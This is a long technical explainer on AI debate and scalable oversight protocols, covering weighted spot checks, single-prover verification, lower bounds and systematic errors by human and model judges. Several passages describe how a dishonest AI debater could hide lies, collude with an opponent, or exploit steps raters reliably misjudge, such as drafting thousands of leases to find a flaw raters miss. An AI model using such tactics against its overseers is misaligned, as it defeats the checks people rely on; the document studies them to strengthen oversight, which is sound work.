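### Where Bob's odds come from

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them changes the result. If she says that six of nine caffeine trials found an improvement, any two of the six form a sensitive block under a majority vote. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all subclaims is the fractional block sensitivity. Finding it is a linear program, which here means minimising a sum subject to limits on other sums.

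For the nine trials, Bob gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the six favourable ones and 0 to the rest. Every pair of favourable trials then weighs 1, and the total weight is 3. This total is equivalent to ρ in prover-estimator debate, so the argument's ρ is also 3. If the rule is instead that all *q* subclaims must hold (a logical "and"), and Alice says they all do, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is *q*.

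Bob draws each subclaim with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In a vote, this gives equal odds to all the subclaims that Alice relies on, but other rules call for uneven odds. Suppose a claim holds if an exam was fair and at least two of three trials found an improvement, and Alice says yes to all four. The exam is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of trials. The weights with the smallest possible total are 1 for the exam and 1/2 for each trial. They add up to 2.5, so Bob draws the exam 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If Alice is lying about a sensitive block, he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a subclaim from it. If he drew all four subclaims with equal odds, he would miss a lie about the exam 75% of the time.

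A dishonest Alice, in turn, wants to spread her lies over the sensitive blocks so that no single subclaim is likely to be false. With six favourable trials, she can copy the dishonest Bob of prover-estimator debate and spread two errors evenly, so that each trial is false with probability 1/3. By a standard theorem about linear programs, her best way of hiding and Bob's best odds always lead to the same number, so neither can improve on 1/3 here.

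The linear program has a condition for every sensitive block, and these blocks are drawn from about 6 × 10²⁹ possible subsets when there are 99 subclaims. When the rule is a vote, symmetry gives the solution immediately. For an irregular rule with many subclaims, Bob might not be able to find the solution, so the protocol works best with simple rules, which Li and colleagues assume.

### Catching a lie after several rounds

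Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Her answers to the subclaims lead to that false answer, or she would already have lost. If someone corrected all her false answers at once, the rule would give the true result, so her false answers form a sensitive block. That block weighs at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the probability that she has lost already or is defending a false leaf claim in front of a person is at least

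1/ρᵈ.

With 99 subclaims per claim and five rounds, the full argument has 99⁵ leaf claims, or about 9.5 billion. If ρ is at most 4 in every round, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A judge who repeats the debate about 4,700 times catches the false answer with probability 99%. Each debate needs only one human answer, and Alice has to answer 495 subclaims in it. She never loses if she is right and plays honestly, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss.

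If every claim in the argument rested on 50 of 99 papers, ρ would be 50, and one debate would be guaranteed only a 1 in 312.5 million chance of exposing a lie. Doubly-efficient debate could settle either argument with one human answer, but only if Alice wrote out all 9.5 billion leaf claims and Bob checked them.

The protocol tolerates fewer errors than the vote. Suppose Alice is right about the conclusion but has misjudged one of the 99 papers. The majority stays the same, but a dishonest Bob who notices her mistake can direct the debate to that paper and win. The completeness theorem therefore assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly.

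### Why step-by-step proofs gain nothing

When the treasurer splits 1,024 receipts in half, the total is right only if both subtotals are right. This is an "and" of two subclaims, so ρ is 2. Ten rounds lead to a single receipt, and Bob's random draws reach the false one with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, the same as if he had picked one receipt at random.

The same is true of any argument that needs all of its *T* steps. Halving it takes log₂ *T* rounds with a ρ of 2, so

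ρᵈ = 2^(log₂ *T*) = *T*.

Splitting the argument into more parts each round doesn't help, because ρ rises as the number of rounds falls. With 32 bundles of 32 receipts, there are two rounds, each with a ρ of 32, and 32² is again 1,024.

| Argument | Leaf claims | ρ | Rounds | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All receipts right, halved each round | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
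| All answers about a lease favourable, in one split | 20,100 | 20,100 | 1 | 1 in 20,100 |
| 66 of 99 papers at every level | 9.5 billion | Under 4 | 5 | Over 1 in 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 papers at every level | 9.5 billion | 50 | 5 | 1 in 312.5 million |

A box of 1,024 receipts is therefore about as hard to spot-check as a sturdy argument with 9.5 billion leaf claims. But if Bob has added up the receipts, he can go straight to the false subtotal instead of relying on random checks. The judge can safely let him choose, because an honest Alice wins whichever subclaims he picks.

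### No checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. It applies when every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaf claims correspond to the same question. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the whole tree of subclaims. If they put *m* questions to human judgment, some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion but change their probability of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ.

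The reason is that Alice can hide her lies so that each leaf claim is false with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. The chance that any of *m* questions is about a false claim is then at most *m*/ρᵈ, and if none is, Bob and the judge see what they would see if nothing were wrong. To be right at least 90% of the time, they need at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 820 questions, while the protocol needs about 2,400 debates to catch a lie with probability 90%.

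This limit counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate counts only the judge's, since Bob predicts the answers to his own questions and this takes no human time. The two results are compatible because in doubly-efficient debate Bob consults the oracle about every step before he objects to one.

The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box. The only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf claim is to ask about it, and the answer reveals nothing about any other leaf claim. Li and colleagues conclude that debate theory must relax this assumption to cover more questions. IP = PSPACE shows how much a judge can gain from seeing inside a computation, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind a human judgment.

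A weaker assumption might be enough. A lawyer who rejects one clause because the notice period is too short will probably reject similar clauses, so real judgments have patterns that a protocol might use. Its guarantee would then hold only where judgments follow those patterns. Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power, but they have no protocol that does this.

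### How the guarantee compares with earlier ones

In prover-estimator debate, Alice can lie on one question in ten thousand with almost no penalty. In the new protocol, every lie carries the same minimum risk, so she gains nothing by choosing when to lie. Bob can also use the same strategy against every opponent, as in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides. For Bob, this means random draws secure the guarantee whatever Alice does, although he would do even better to go directly to the lie if he knew where it was.

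Bob also needs much less computation. In prover-estimator debate with nine subclaims per round, the bound on his computation includes a factor of about 1.2 billion, whereas here he needs the solution to a small linear program and some random numbers.

The number of debates needed doesn't improve in the same way. With ρ = 3 and five rounds, the stakes in prover-estimator debate grow 243-fold, so Alice's reward for honesty is small compared with the largest gains and losses. In the new protocol, one debate may have only a 1 in 243 chance of exposing a lie. If developers run one debate per question, a dishonest Alice can still win almost every time, and training has to learn from her rare losses.

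### What a single prover cannot do

Bob's part in this protocol doesn't require a powerful AI system, because the judge's own computer could calculate the weights and sample the subclaims. Chen and colleagues had already dropped the opponent in July 2026. In their protocols, a single prover, Alice, defends her answer to a judge who has time to ask the oracle only a few questions.

This can't work for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random. For any running time, there are computations that no judge can check with far fewer oracle queries than the computation makes.

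In the lease example, suppose a computation asks 20,100 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A cheating Alice picks one question at random, gives the wrong answer to it, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. A judge who doesn't ask that question finds no error in the proof, even though the result is false. If the judge asks 1,000 questions, the chance of including that one is about 5%, so Alice gets the false result accepted almost as often as an honest prover does with a true one.

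Chang and colleagues used a similar argument in the 1990s for counts that no real prover could carry out. Barbara and colleagues extended the limit to computations that a prover can finish. The cheating prover in their argument needs hardly more computing power than an honest one, so the limit applies even if the judge only has to withstand opponents with realistic resources. Cryptography usually helps by ruling out cheats that would take too much computation, but it doesn't rule out this one.

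An honest Bob removes the difficulty. He does the same computation, finds the answer Alice reversed, and points to it, so the judge asks only one question.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by covering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, 16 wrong answers can't reverse the majority, so ε is 16/99, or about 0.16.

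Their most economical protocol has three steps:

1. Alice runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a hash of the record. She uses a Merkle tree, as in disputes over computer programs, so that she can later reveal single entries but can't change them.
2. She proves that she has a record that matches the hash and that the computation accepts if its answers are taken as given.
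3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. The judge accepts if all the answers match.

Step 2 involves no human judgment. Once the answers are recorded, checking what follows from them is an ordinary computation, and Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to prove the result of such a computation with a short exchange of messages. The judge only has to check whether the recorded answers are true.

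If Alice's result is false, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14%. For the 99 papers, this takes 13 checks. The number of checks depends only on ε, so 13 would also be enough for a million papers with the same share of support.

The hash and Kilian's method protect the judge only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that withstand provers with unlimited computing power. In these versions, the judge does more work, and the number of questions grows with the number of layers in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

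Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. Bob's uneven weights make each check more likely to find a false answer. A judge who draws uniformly from all 99 papers may find one only 17 times in 99, whereas Bob ignores the 33 papers that Alice has already conceded and finds one at least 17 times in 66. Over five levels, the judge would need about 6,700 uniform draws from the 9.5 billion leaf claims for each expected hit, compared with about 880 debates.

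Alice's work differs even more. With a single prover, she must carry out the entire computation and record all 9.5 billion answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she expands only the subclaims that Bob draws, and she can decide how to split each one when the debate reaches it.

### Contracts are not robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural condition for much the same reason Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave for their Lipschitz condition and for stable arguments. That reasoning applies well to a review of published studies.

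Robustness doesn't fit the legal contract that Chen and colleagues use as their opening example, because one wrong answer about a clause can change the result. The judge therefore can't rely on robustness to avoid asking about everything.

Majority votes among raters, the suggested remedy, protect the result against scattered mistakes but not against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose 101 raters answer each of the 20,100 questions about a lease, and the raters always agree. To hide one bad clause, Alice has to falsify 51 of about two million answers, or one in 40,000. The judge would need roughly 40,000 random checks to expect to find one false answer, about twice the number of questions in the original procedure.

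Majority votes worked better in doubly-efficient debate, where they only had to stop small errors across all the questions from adding up. Bob had to find any large error concentrated in one place.

### One question to a polynomial

In another protocol, Chen and colleagues drop robustness and instead assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and commits to both. The judge picks a random number *u* and asks Alice for the value of each polynomial at *u*. The judge then queries the oracle once, at the first value, to check that it returns the second. If even one recorded answer is false, the polynomial of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the check almost certainly fails. As before, Alice also proves that the rest of the computation follows from her record. The protocol's security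 depends on the difficulty of a lattice problem.

This lets the judge check fragile computations with one question, but a person can't be the oracle, because a random *u* almost never corresponds to a question in ordinary language. The protocol for IP = PSPACE has the same problem. Databases are a better fit because a table of values can be extended to a polynomial, though the judge needs reliable access to that polynomial. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, which would be closer to the patterns in real human judgments.

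### Rewinding the prover

In the robust protocol, the hash stops Alice from changing her record once she knows which entries the judge wants. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash with a snapshot of the model, which the judge saves when the model has settled on its record and restores before asking for each entry. An operator can do this to an AI system but not to a person. Restoring the snapshot removes earlier questions from the model's memory, so it can't adapt its answers to them. Cross-examination uses fresh copies of a debater for the same purpose.

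The judge still needs only about 1/ε questions, and the guarantee now holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't restore. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage because it rests on unproven assumptions that AI is now bringing under closer scrutiny.

One test of the protocol used the same kind of judge as the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, a neural network that sees only six bright pixels. The computation ran this network on up to 67 million random six-pixel views of one image and determined whether most of its verdicts were for a given digit. However many views there were, the judge needed only 74 to 80 verdicts and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. Reversing the majority on a typical image would have required changing around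 31% of the verdicts, so about 76 random checks would almost certainly have found a false one.

The result is weak evidence about harder tasks. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images on which the majority was clear, and they acknowledge that the judge could have estimated a simple majority by sampling about as many views without a prover. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier ones, and the computation in their test did neither. The prover also took about 60 times as long as just running the computation.

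*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), which is mainly about keeping the underlying data private, describes another way to do without an opponent. The oracle digitally signs each answer, and Alice proves that she has a complete record of properly signed answers. The judge then doesn't have to ask the oracle anything, and the method works even when one wrong answer could change the result, as with a lease. But Alice can't sign her own predictions of what a lawyer would say, so a lawyer would have to answer all 20,100 questions and sign the answers, which saves no human effort. The method is more useful when a laboratory or a database supplies the answers.

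### Does debate need a truthful debater?

Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on a truthful debater, but this objection partly applies to their own protocols. Debate needs an honest Alice when the claim is true and an honest Bob when it is false. A protocol with a single prover removes the need for an honest Bob, but it still needs an honest Alice because nobody else can defend the right answer. Removing the need for an honest Bob matters more for safety, since a Bob who deliberately keeps quiet lets a false answer through, while an uncooperative Alice only deprives the judge of a right one.

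Chen and colleagues also object that the debaters must be equally able, but the theorems require less than that. Bob can be stronger than Alice without harm, because an honest Alice wins against any opponent. The danger is that Bob may be too weak to find Alice's errors.

For arguments that tolerate errors, these objections are a good reason not to rely on a second AI system. The judge can do the spot checks alone, including the weighted draws of Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues do need a full description of the computation that Alice is supposed to carry out, and they leave open what to do when nobody can describe the task that way. The recursive protocol requires less, since the parties only have to agree on how subclaims combine.

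For fragile arguments, the judge has no substitute for Bob. An auditor who picks the treasurer's receipts at random has to examine most of them to have a good chance of finding a single false one, but has to examine only one if Bob points out the false receipt. An opponent therefore lets the judge check just one step even when a single error would make the whole answer wrong, provided that the opponent can find the error and wants to point it out.

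An obfuscated argument leaves Bob unable to find the false receipt, so he does no better than the auditor's random draw. A judge could guard against this by letting Bob choose the path in some debates and drawing it at random in others. The random debates would keep the 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a lie even if Bob were incompetent or working with Alice.

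## When a person must decide a step that no evidence can settle

Whether Bob chooses the path through an argument or draws it at random, the path ends at a leaf claim that somebody has to judge. An auditor can settle some of these claims by reading a receipt, but no document can settle whether a supplier will still be in business in three years or whether a contract clause is fair. The theorems about human judgment assume that the oracle answers correctly even for claims like these. "Correctly" can mean two things here, and they lead to different guarantees.

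### Two readings of the oracle

On the first reading, the raters' judgment defines the right answer. A clause is fair if the raters would call it fair, and no other fact could prove them wrong. On the second reading, the raters are measuring a fact that doesn't depend on what they think, so a lawyer who finds no conflict between two clauses can be wrong.

The proofs are the same on both readings. On the first, completeness and soundness hold as stated, and a debate reveals what the raters would conclude if they answered every question in the procedure. This saves a lot of work, but if all the raters share a false belief about tenancy law, the debate reproduces that belief. On the second reading, a debate gives true answers about the world, provided the raters are right about every step the debaters might put to them.

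Theorists usually adopt the first reading, while plans for using debate tend to need the second. UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where developers can rely on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" as a condition of their safety argument. Human input can be good or bad only if something other than the input determines the right answer.

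Even on a question of value, a quick verdict can be wrong if the standard is what people would think after reflection, because the verdict is then only an estimate of that considered view. For example, a rater might call a two-week notice period fair, then reconsider on learning how long it takes to find a flat in that city.

### Kinds of leaf claims

Suppose Alice recommends that a company keep its payroll software, and Bob disputes the recommendation. Depending on where he attacks, the debate could end at any of these claims:

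| What kind of claim | Example | Is the oracle's answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable in a record | The server runs version 2.4 of the encryption library | Yes, if the record is genuine |
| Checkable by reasoning | A flaw found only in versions before 2.3 does not affect this server | Usually, if the step is short |
| Forecast | The supplier will still be repairing security flaws in three years | Only about what raters expect |
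| Motive | The supplier kept quiet about an earlier flaw to protect its sales | Only about what raters suspect |
| Value judgment | Paying wages a day late once a year is acceptable | Yes, on the first reading |
| Learned from many examples | Programs written in this style tend to have hidden flaws | Only about what raters find plausible |

Anyone with access to the server can look up the installed version, and everyone who looks will get the same answer. People can judge short steps of reasoning nearly as reliably, although some steps mislead most people. Suppose a test for a rare disease is right 99% of the time, one person in 10,000 has the disease, and Alice claims that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Many raters would agree. But among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of those test positive, while about 10,000 healthy people also test positive, so the chance of illness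 is only about 1%. Bob can correct the raters by splitting the claim into these sums, which are easier to judge.

He can't do this with a forecast. In three years it will be known whether the supplier is repairing flaws, but training can't wait that long. Developers can score raters on past forecasts to learn how often they are right in general. Motives may never be known. The supplier's emails could make one explanation more likely, but an executive's reasons for keeping quiet may not be recorded anywhere, and the debaters may know no more about them than the judge does.

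Value judgments fit the first reading best. If raters disagree about late wages, the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate can handle the disagreement by having Alice state what share of them would say yes.

The last kind of claim is a learned shortcut, like the model's sense of which clauses courts strike down, so no rater can review the evidence for it. The judge could test Alice on programs whose flaws are already known. A good score would be a reason to trust her in general, but a dishonest Alice could score well and still lie about this program.

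People have sometimes judged well because they knew things that the AI systems did not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed, and conclude in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that this extra knowledge probably contributed to the good results. The advantage shrinks as models improve, and judges will meet more claims that they can't check against what they know.

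### Random and systematic errors

If each rater has a 10% chance of misjudging a claim, independently of the others, a majority vote removes nearly all the errors. A panel of 15 is wrong only if at least eight of its members are, and the chance of that is

Σ (from *k* = 8 to 15) of C(15, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9¹⁵⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.000034,

or about 3 in 100,000. C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of 15.

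Voting helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If 60% of raters fall for a misleading claim, a panel is more likely to fall for it than a single rater.

| Raters on the panel | Chance of a wrong verdict if 10% of raters misjudge the claim | If 60% misjudge it | If all misjudge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 79% | 100% |
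| 101 | Practically zero | 98% | 100% |

Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of a million possible steps and always wrong about the other 1,000. On an ordinary test, this judge would look much better than the rater who errs 10% of the time. But asking the judge 15 times about one of those 1,000 steps produces the same wrong answer each time, and debaters can learn which steps they are. If panels of 15 raters with random errors judged all million steps, they would make only about 34 mistakes, and nobody could predict which steps those would be.

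Training tolerates random errors for a similar reason. A neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Human errors are often less random. For example, someone who hopes a new safety method will work may repeatedly accept weak evidence for it.

### Who can exploit a systematic error

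Suppose Alice writes out all million steps and the raters are supposed to measure facts. If she is honest, the raters would still reject about 1,000 of her true statements. A dishonest Bob can win by pointing to any one of these, so completeness fails. Shorter arguments are not much safer. A lease check with 20,100 questions would contain about 20 that the raters misjudge, and if such errors were independent, the chance of a lease check with no errors would be about two in a billion.

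A dishonest Alice has a harder task, because her lie has to fall on a step the raters misjudge and also lead to the false conclusion. If a lease has one bad clause, she has to lie about that clause or about what follows from it. The raters will miss a lie about the clause only if it is one they misjudge, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. When they do miss it, soundness fails, even if an honest Bob names the right step.

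Alice's chances improve if she drafts the lease herself and looks for a flaw that the raters will miss. If each flawed draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw they will miss, 5,000 independent drafts give her a 99% chance of finding at least one.

On the first reading, the raters' 1,000 verdicts are right by definition. An honest Alice gives the answers the raters would give, so Bob has nothing to attack. But she can still submit the draft with the hidden flaw and count as honest under the theorem, because the raters would approve every step. The theorem therefore doesn't help the client who wanted a sound lease.

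Training also pushes debaters towards the first reading, even if developers intend the second. When raters would misjudge a step, a debater wins by predicting their mistake rather than by stating the truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may look unlike human ones. An error rate measured on ordinary questions can therefore be far lower than the rate on the questions debaters end up asking.

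Random draws protect an honest Alice from an opponent who looks for steps that raters misjudge, but a draw will still occasionally land on one. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a judge who repeats a debate 4,700 times can reject Alice's answer after a single loss. If 0.1% of draws land on a true claim that the raters reject, an honest Alice would have a 99% chance of losing at least once, so the judge would have to count losses instead of rejecting her answer after one.

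The direction of the judge's mistakes also affects which debater benefits. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while another accepts 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. On an even mix of true and false claims, both are right 80% of the time. But a lying Alice would do better with the first judge, and a Bob who attacks true claims would do better with the second. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modeling such judges in debate experiments with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The method measures a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is the same for these two judges, separately from the judge's tendency to accept claims. This would help developers correct a general tendency to accept or reject claims, but it wouldn't identify which steps a judge gets wrong.

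### Judging a step out of context

Debate saves work because the judge sees one step and ignores the rest, which is fine for a step of pure logic. But a clause that makes the tenant pay for all repairs sounds unfair on its own, but may be reasonable if the rent is a tenth of the usual price. The question to the rater therefore has to mention the rent and anything else that bears on fairness. In the theorems, *l* is the length of a query, so if everything in a contract bears on whether one clause is fair, *l* is the length of the contract. The judge still makes only one query, but a person has to read the whole document to answer it.

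A judge can also lack context because they don't know the relevant concepts. In a forum discussion of Google DeepMind's safety research, a critic imagined an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The judge is a manager who doesn't know why perpetual motion is impossible. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and the manager is convinced.

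The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the opponent could split the case into four claims: energy can't be created, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and these three together rule out endless electricity. The manager would judge only the claim in dispute. If the inventor disputed the first, the opponent could split it into claims about how often people have tested the principle, what the tests found and whether scientists accept it. The manager could pick the right winner without understanding physics.

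The critic asked what would happen if the manager wanted to know what energy is and no explanation helped. The critic thought gaps in understanding this large were common even between people. Shah accepted that debate with arbitrarily capable AI systems depends on judges who could grasp any concept, given unlimited time and explanation. But Shah did not expect such large gaps in practice, and wanted developers to keep the gap small by improving judges and debaters together.

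Shah's answer works well for perpetual motion because a manager can look up how often the relevant physics has been tested and what scientists think of it. If an AI system relied on a principle that no scientist had examined, the opponent would have no such record to appeal to. Shah thought debate could probably still work without appeals to authority, but found it harder to describe how such a debate would go. Shah also considered it out of scope if the debaters sincerely believe that the box works, because debate is meant to find the best answer given what the AI systems know, and that answer can be wrong.

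### Judges who weigh evidence

If a leaf claim is a forecast or a claim about someone's motive, the judge has to weigh whatever the debaters say about it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of a judge who does this. In their model, a list of features describes the world completely, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features. Both debaters see all the features. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

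The judge in the model can verify one feature per debate. This is enough to punish a lie that the opponent points out, so the model leaves out lies about features. The judge is also better than any human judge, because it starts with correct probabilities and makes only one mistake in updating them, which is to ignore that the debaters chose what to reveal.

Truth wins if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the winning answer can be completely wrong. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate does badly:

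- **Unfair questions.** One side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a contract is sound only if all ten of its clauses are, and the judge gives each clause an even chance. After the honest debater has shown that six are sound, the judge still gives the whole contract a chance of only 1/2⁴, or about 6%. The opponent just has to avoid revealing the other four.
- **Unstable debates.** If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, the judge may stay at 50% until the last one comes out. A judge who expects nearly all features to be 0 may instead become confident after every revelation and reverse the verdict after the next.
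- **Distracting evidence.** The dishonest debater reveals a fact that looks fatal to the other side's case. The honest debater then has to spend a turn revealing an equally surprising fact that repairs it. With enough such pairs, the debate runs out of time.

These results don't contradict the theorems, because the debaters in this model can't make claims about many features at once. In the treasurer's game, Alice's total commits her to two subtotals and finally to a single receipt. With the ten-clause contract, Alice likewise claims that all ten clauses are sound, Bob has to name one that isn't, and the judge checks it. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. But when nobody can split the claim about Bob's clause any further, the judge hears arguments for and against it, and the debaters can again stall or choose evidence selectively.

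The model suggests a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the right answer. When debaters who play optimally give different answers, the second speaker gains an advantage equal to the difference between the answers. If swapping the speaking order noticeably changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. Little or no change is less informative, because a systematic error can favour the same side in either order.

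Reports that share a source count for less than independent ones. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier acted in bad faith, and Alice presents three reports, each four times as likely to exist if the supplier did than if it didn't. If the reports are independent, the odds of bad faith become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A judge who sees one report at a time can't tell these cases apart. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing protocols such as debate may not work for research that is hard to supervise, partly because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

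### Mistakes that someone can explain

A judge's mistake does less harm if a debater can talk the judge out of it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) bases a case for debate on the assumption that every bad argument has a defeater, which is an explanation of why the argument is bad that a person would accept. Demski also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. This extends Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that someone could always explain to people why a terrible outcome is terrible. Demski says Armstrong's suggestion isn't clearly true or false, though it seems odd to say that something violates our values if no explanation could make us see it.

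The model of the judge also differs from the one in the PSPACE theorem, which assumes a judge who has limited time but makes no mistakes. Demski imagines someone who asks an AI system for the shortest delivery route through a set of cities, then approves any route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. A perfect judge could verify a proposed route after one statement, but this judge needs a second debater just to point out the trick. On this view, correcting the judge's mistakes uses up the extra rounds that would otherwise take debate from NP to PSPACE.

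Demski proposed a scoring rule to encourage debaters to concede when they are wrong. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two. A debater can therefore expect to gain points from attempting a refutation only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted by the opponent's next reply.

In the comments, Shah questioned whether this helped. If every argument, honest or dishonest, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable way to play. If convincing dishonest replies run out before the debate ends, the honest side makes the last convincing reply, and the usual zero-sum rules are enough.

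Demski conceded that the benefit of the new scoring rule depended on assumptions under which debate seemed bound to fail anyway, but still hoped that honest replies would be easier to find during training. Shah withdrew an earlier argument that Demski's assumption implies that every right answer has a tree of subclaims a person can verify.

The exchange divides the judge's 1,000 systematic errors into two groups. Some disappear once Bob explains them, as with the medical test. For the rest, Alice has an equally persuasive reply to anything Bob says, and no arrangement of points or turns will help. The theorems require that the second group be empty, or at least that the debaters be unable to exploit it.

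### Letting Bob overrule some verdicts

A procedure can avoid a systematic error by reaching the same conclusion through different questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, thinks this is a lot to ask of the procedure's designer and proposes changing the debate instead. Irving assumes that raters are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows where these errors are. Irving then adds a rule that lets Bob choose a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ, and replace the oracle's answer with any answer he likes whenever one of them comes up.

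If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can supply the true answers to exactly the questions that the raters get wrong. The debate then proceeds as if the raters made no mistakes, and Alice loses. If her conclusion is true, a dishonest Bob will supply the false answers that hurt her most, so her argument has to survive those errors. With debaters of unlimited power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

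With a million equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1%, Bob can replace 1,000 answers, enough to cover every systematic error in the earlier example. Like other methods that require arguments to tolerate errors, this one can work for a robust review of published papers but not for a lease check.

The rule also depends on the choice of μ. Irving contrasts the questions that people normally receive with those that trained debaters put to them, which can be very different. Raters who are wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on every question in a debate if the debaters steer each dispute towards that 0.1%. Developers can watch debates to see which questions the debaters ask. But they still have to assume that raters answer most of those questions correctly, and further training may change which questions the debaters ask.

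A broad μ causes the opposite problem. If μ covers a billion equally likely questions, the 20,100 about one lease make up about 0.002% of them. With an ε of 0.1%, Bob can overrule the raters on every question about that lease, so Alice can't win however good her argument is. One reader illustrated this problem with computer programs that may or may not run for ever.

Writing down Bob's set of questions would also take far too long. Irving's solution is to save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Whenever a question for the raters comes up, the judge restores Cliff and asks whether to overrule their answer. To check that Cliff doesn't overrule too often, the judge tests him on random questions from μ, which takes no human effort because only Cliff has to respond. If he is allowed to overrule 0.1% of answers but overrules 1%, he will overrule about 30 in a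 sample of 3,000 questions instead of the permitted three.

Cliff has to work out in advance which verdicts anywhere in the argument are worth overruling, and this could be very hard. Irving considered letting him decide gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same question, so it isn't clear how to divide the permitted replacements among them. The result for debaters with unlimited computing power may also weaken when that power is limited, because they can take account only of sets of errors that can be described efficiently. This may matter less if human errors follow simple patterns, such as approving anything "peaceful".

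Another reader asked how anyone could find the right value of ε when many of the questions people have to judge have no known right answers. One reply suggested giving a sample of the questions to a team of experts with plenty of time. Their answers will sometimes be more accurate than a single rater's, and comparing the two gives an estimate of the rater's errors. The comparison misses any mistake that the experts also make.

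The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The reply acknowledged that this isn't a great option. The method sets ε by how much protection the system can have while still making progress, and the raters' actual error rate could still be higher than ε.

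## When a model judges the step and training must find the honest strategy

In the theorems, people answer the judge's questions. During training, this would take too much of their time even if each debate needed only one answer. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each leaf claim, half a million training debates would take about 20 years of full-time work. Developers therefore usually let a language model decide, so the debaters are rewarded for persuading an approximation of a person. The theorems also prove only that a winning honest strategy exists, and training still has to find it.

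### A model in the judge's place

Buhl and colleagues distinguish the human judgment, H, from the model that simulates it, S. H may be incorrect, and S may not match H. If raters misjudge 1% of steps and the model disagrees with the raters on 2%, the model may be wrong on as many as 3%. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask for a limit only on the systematic errors of both H and S.

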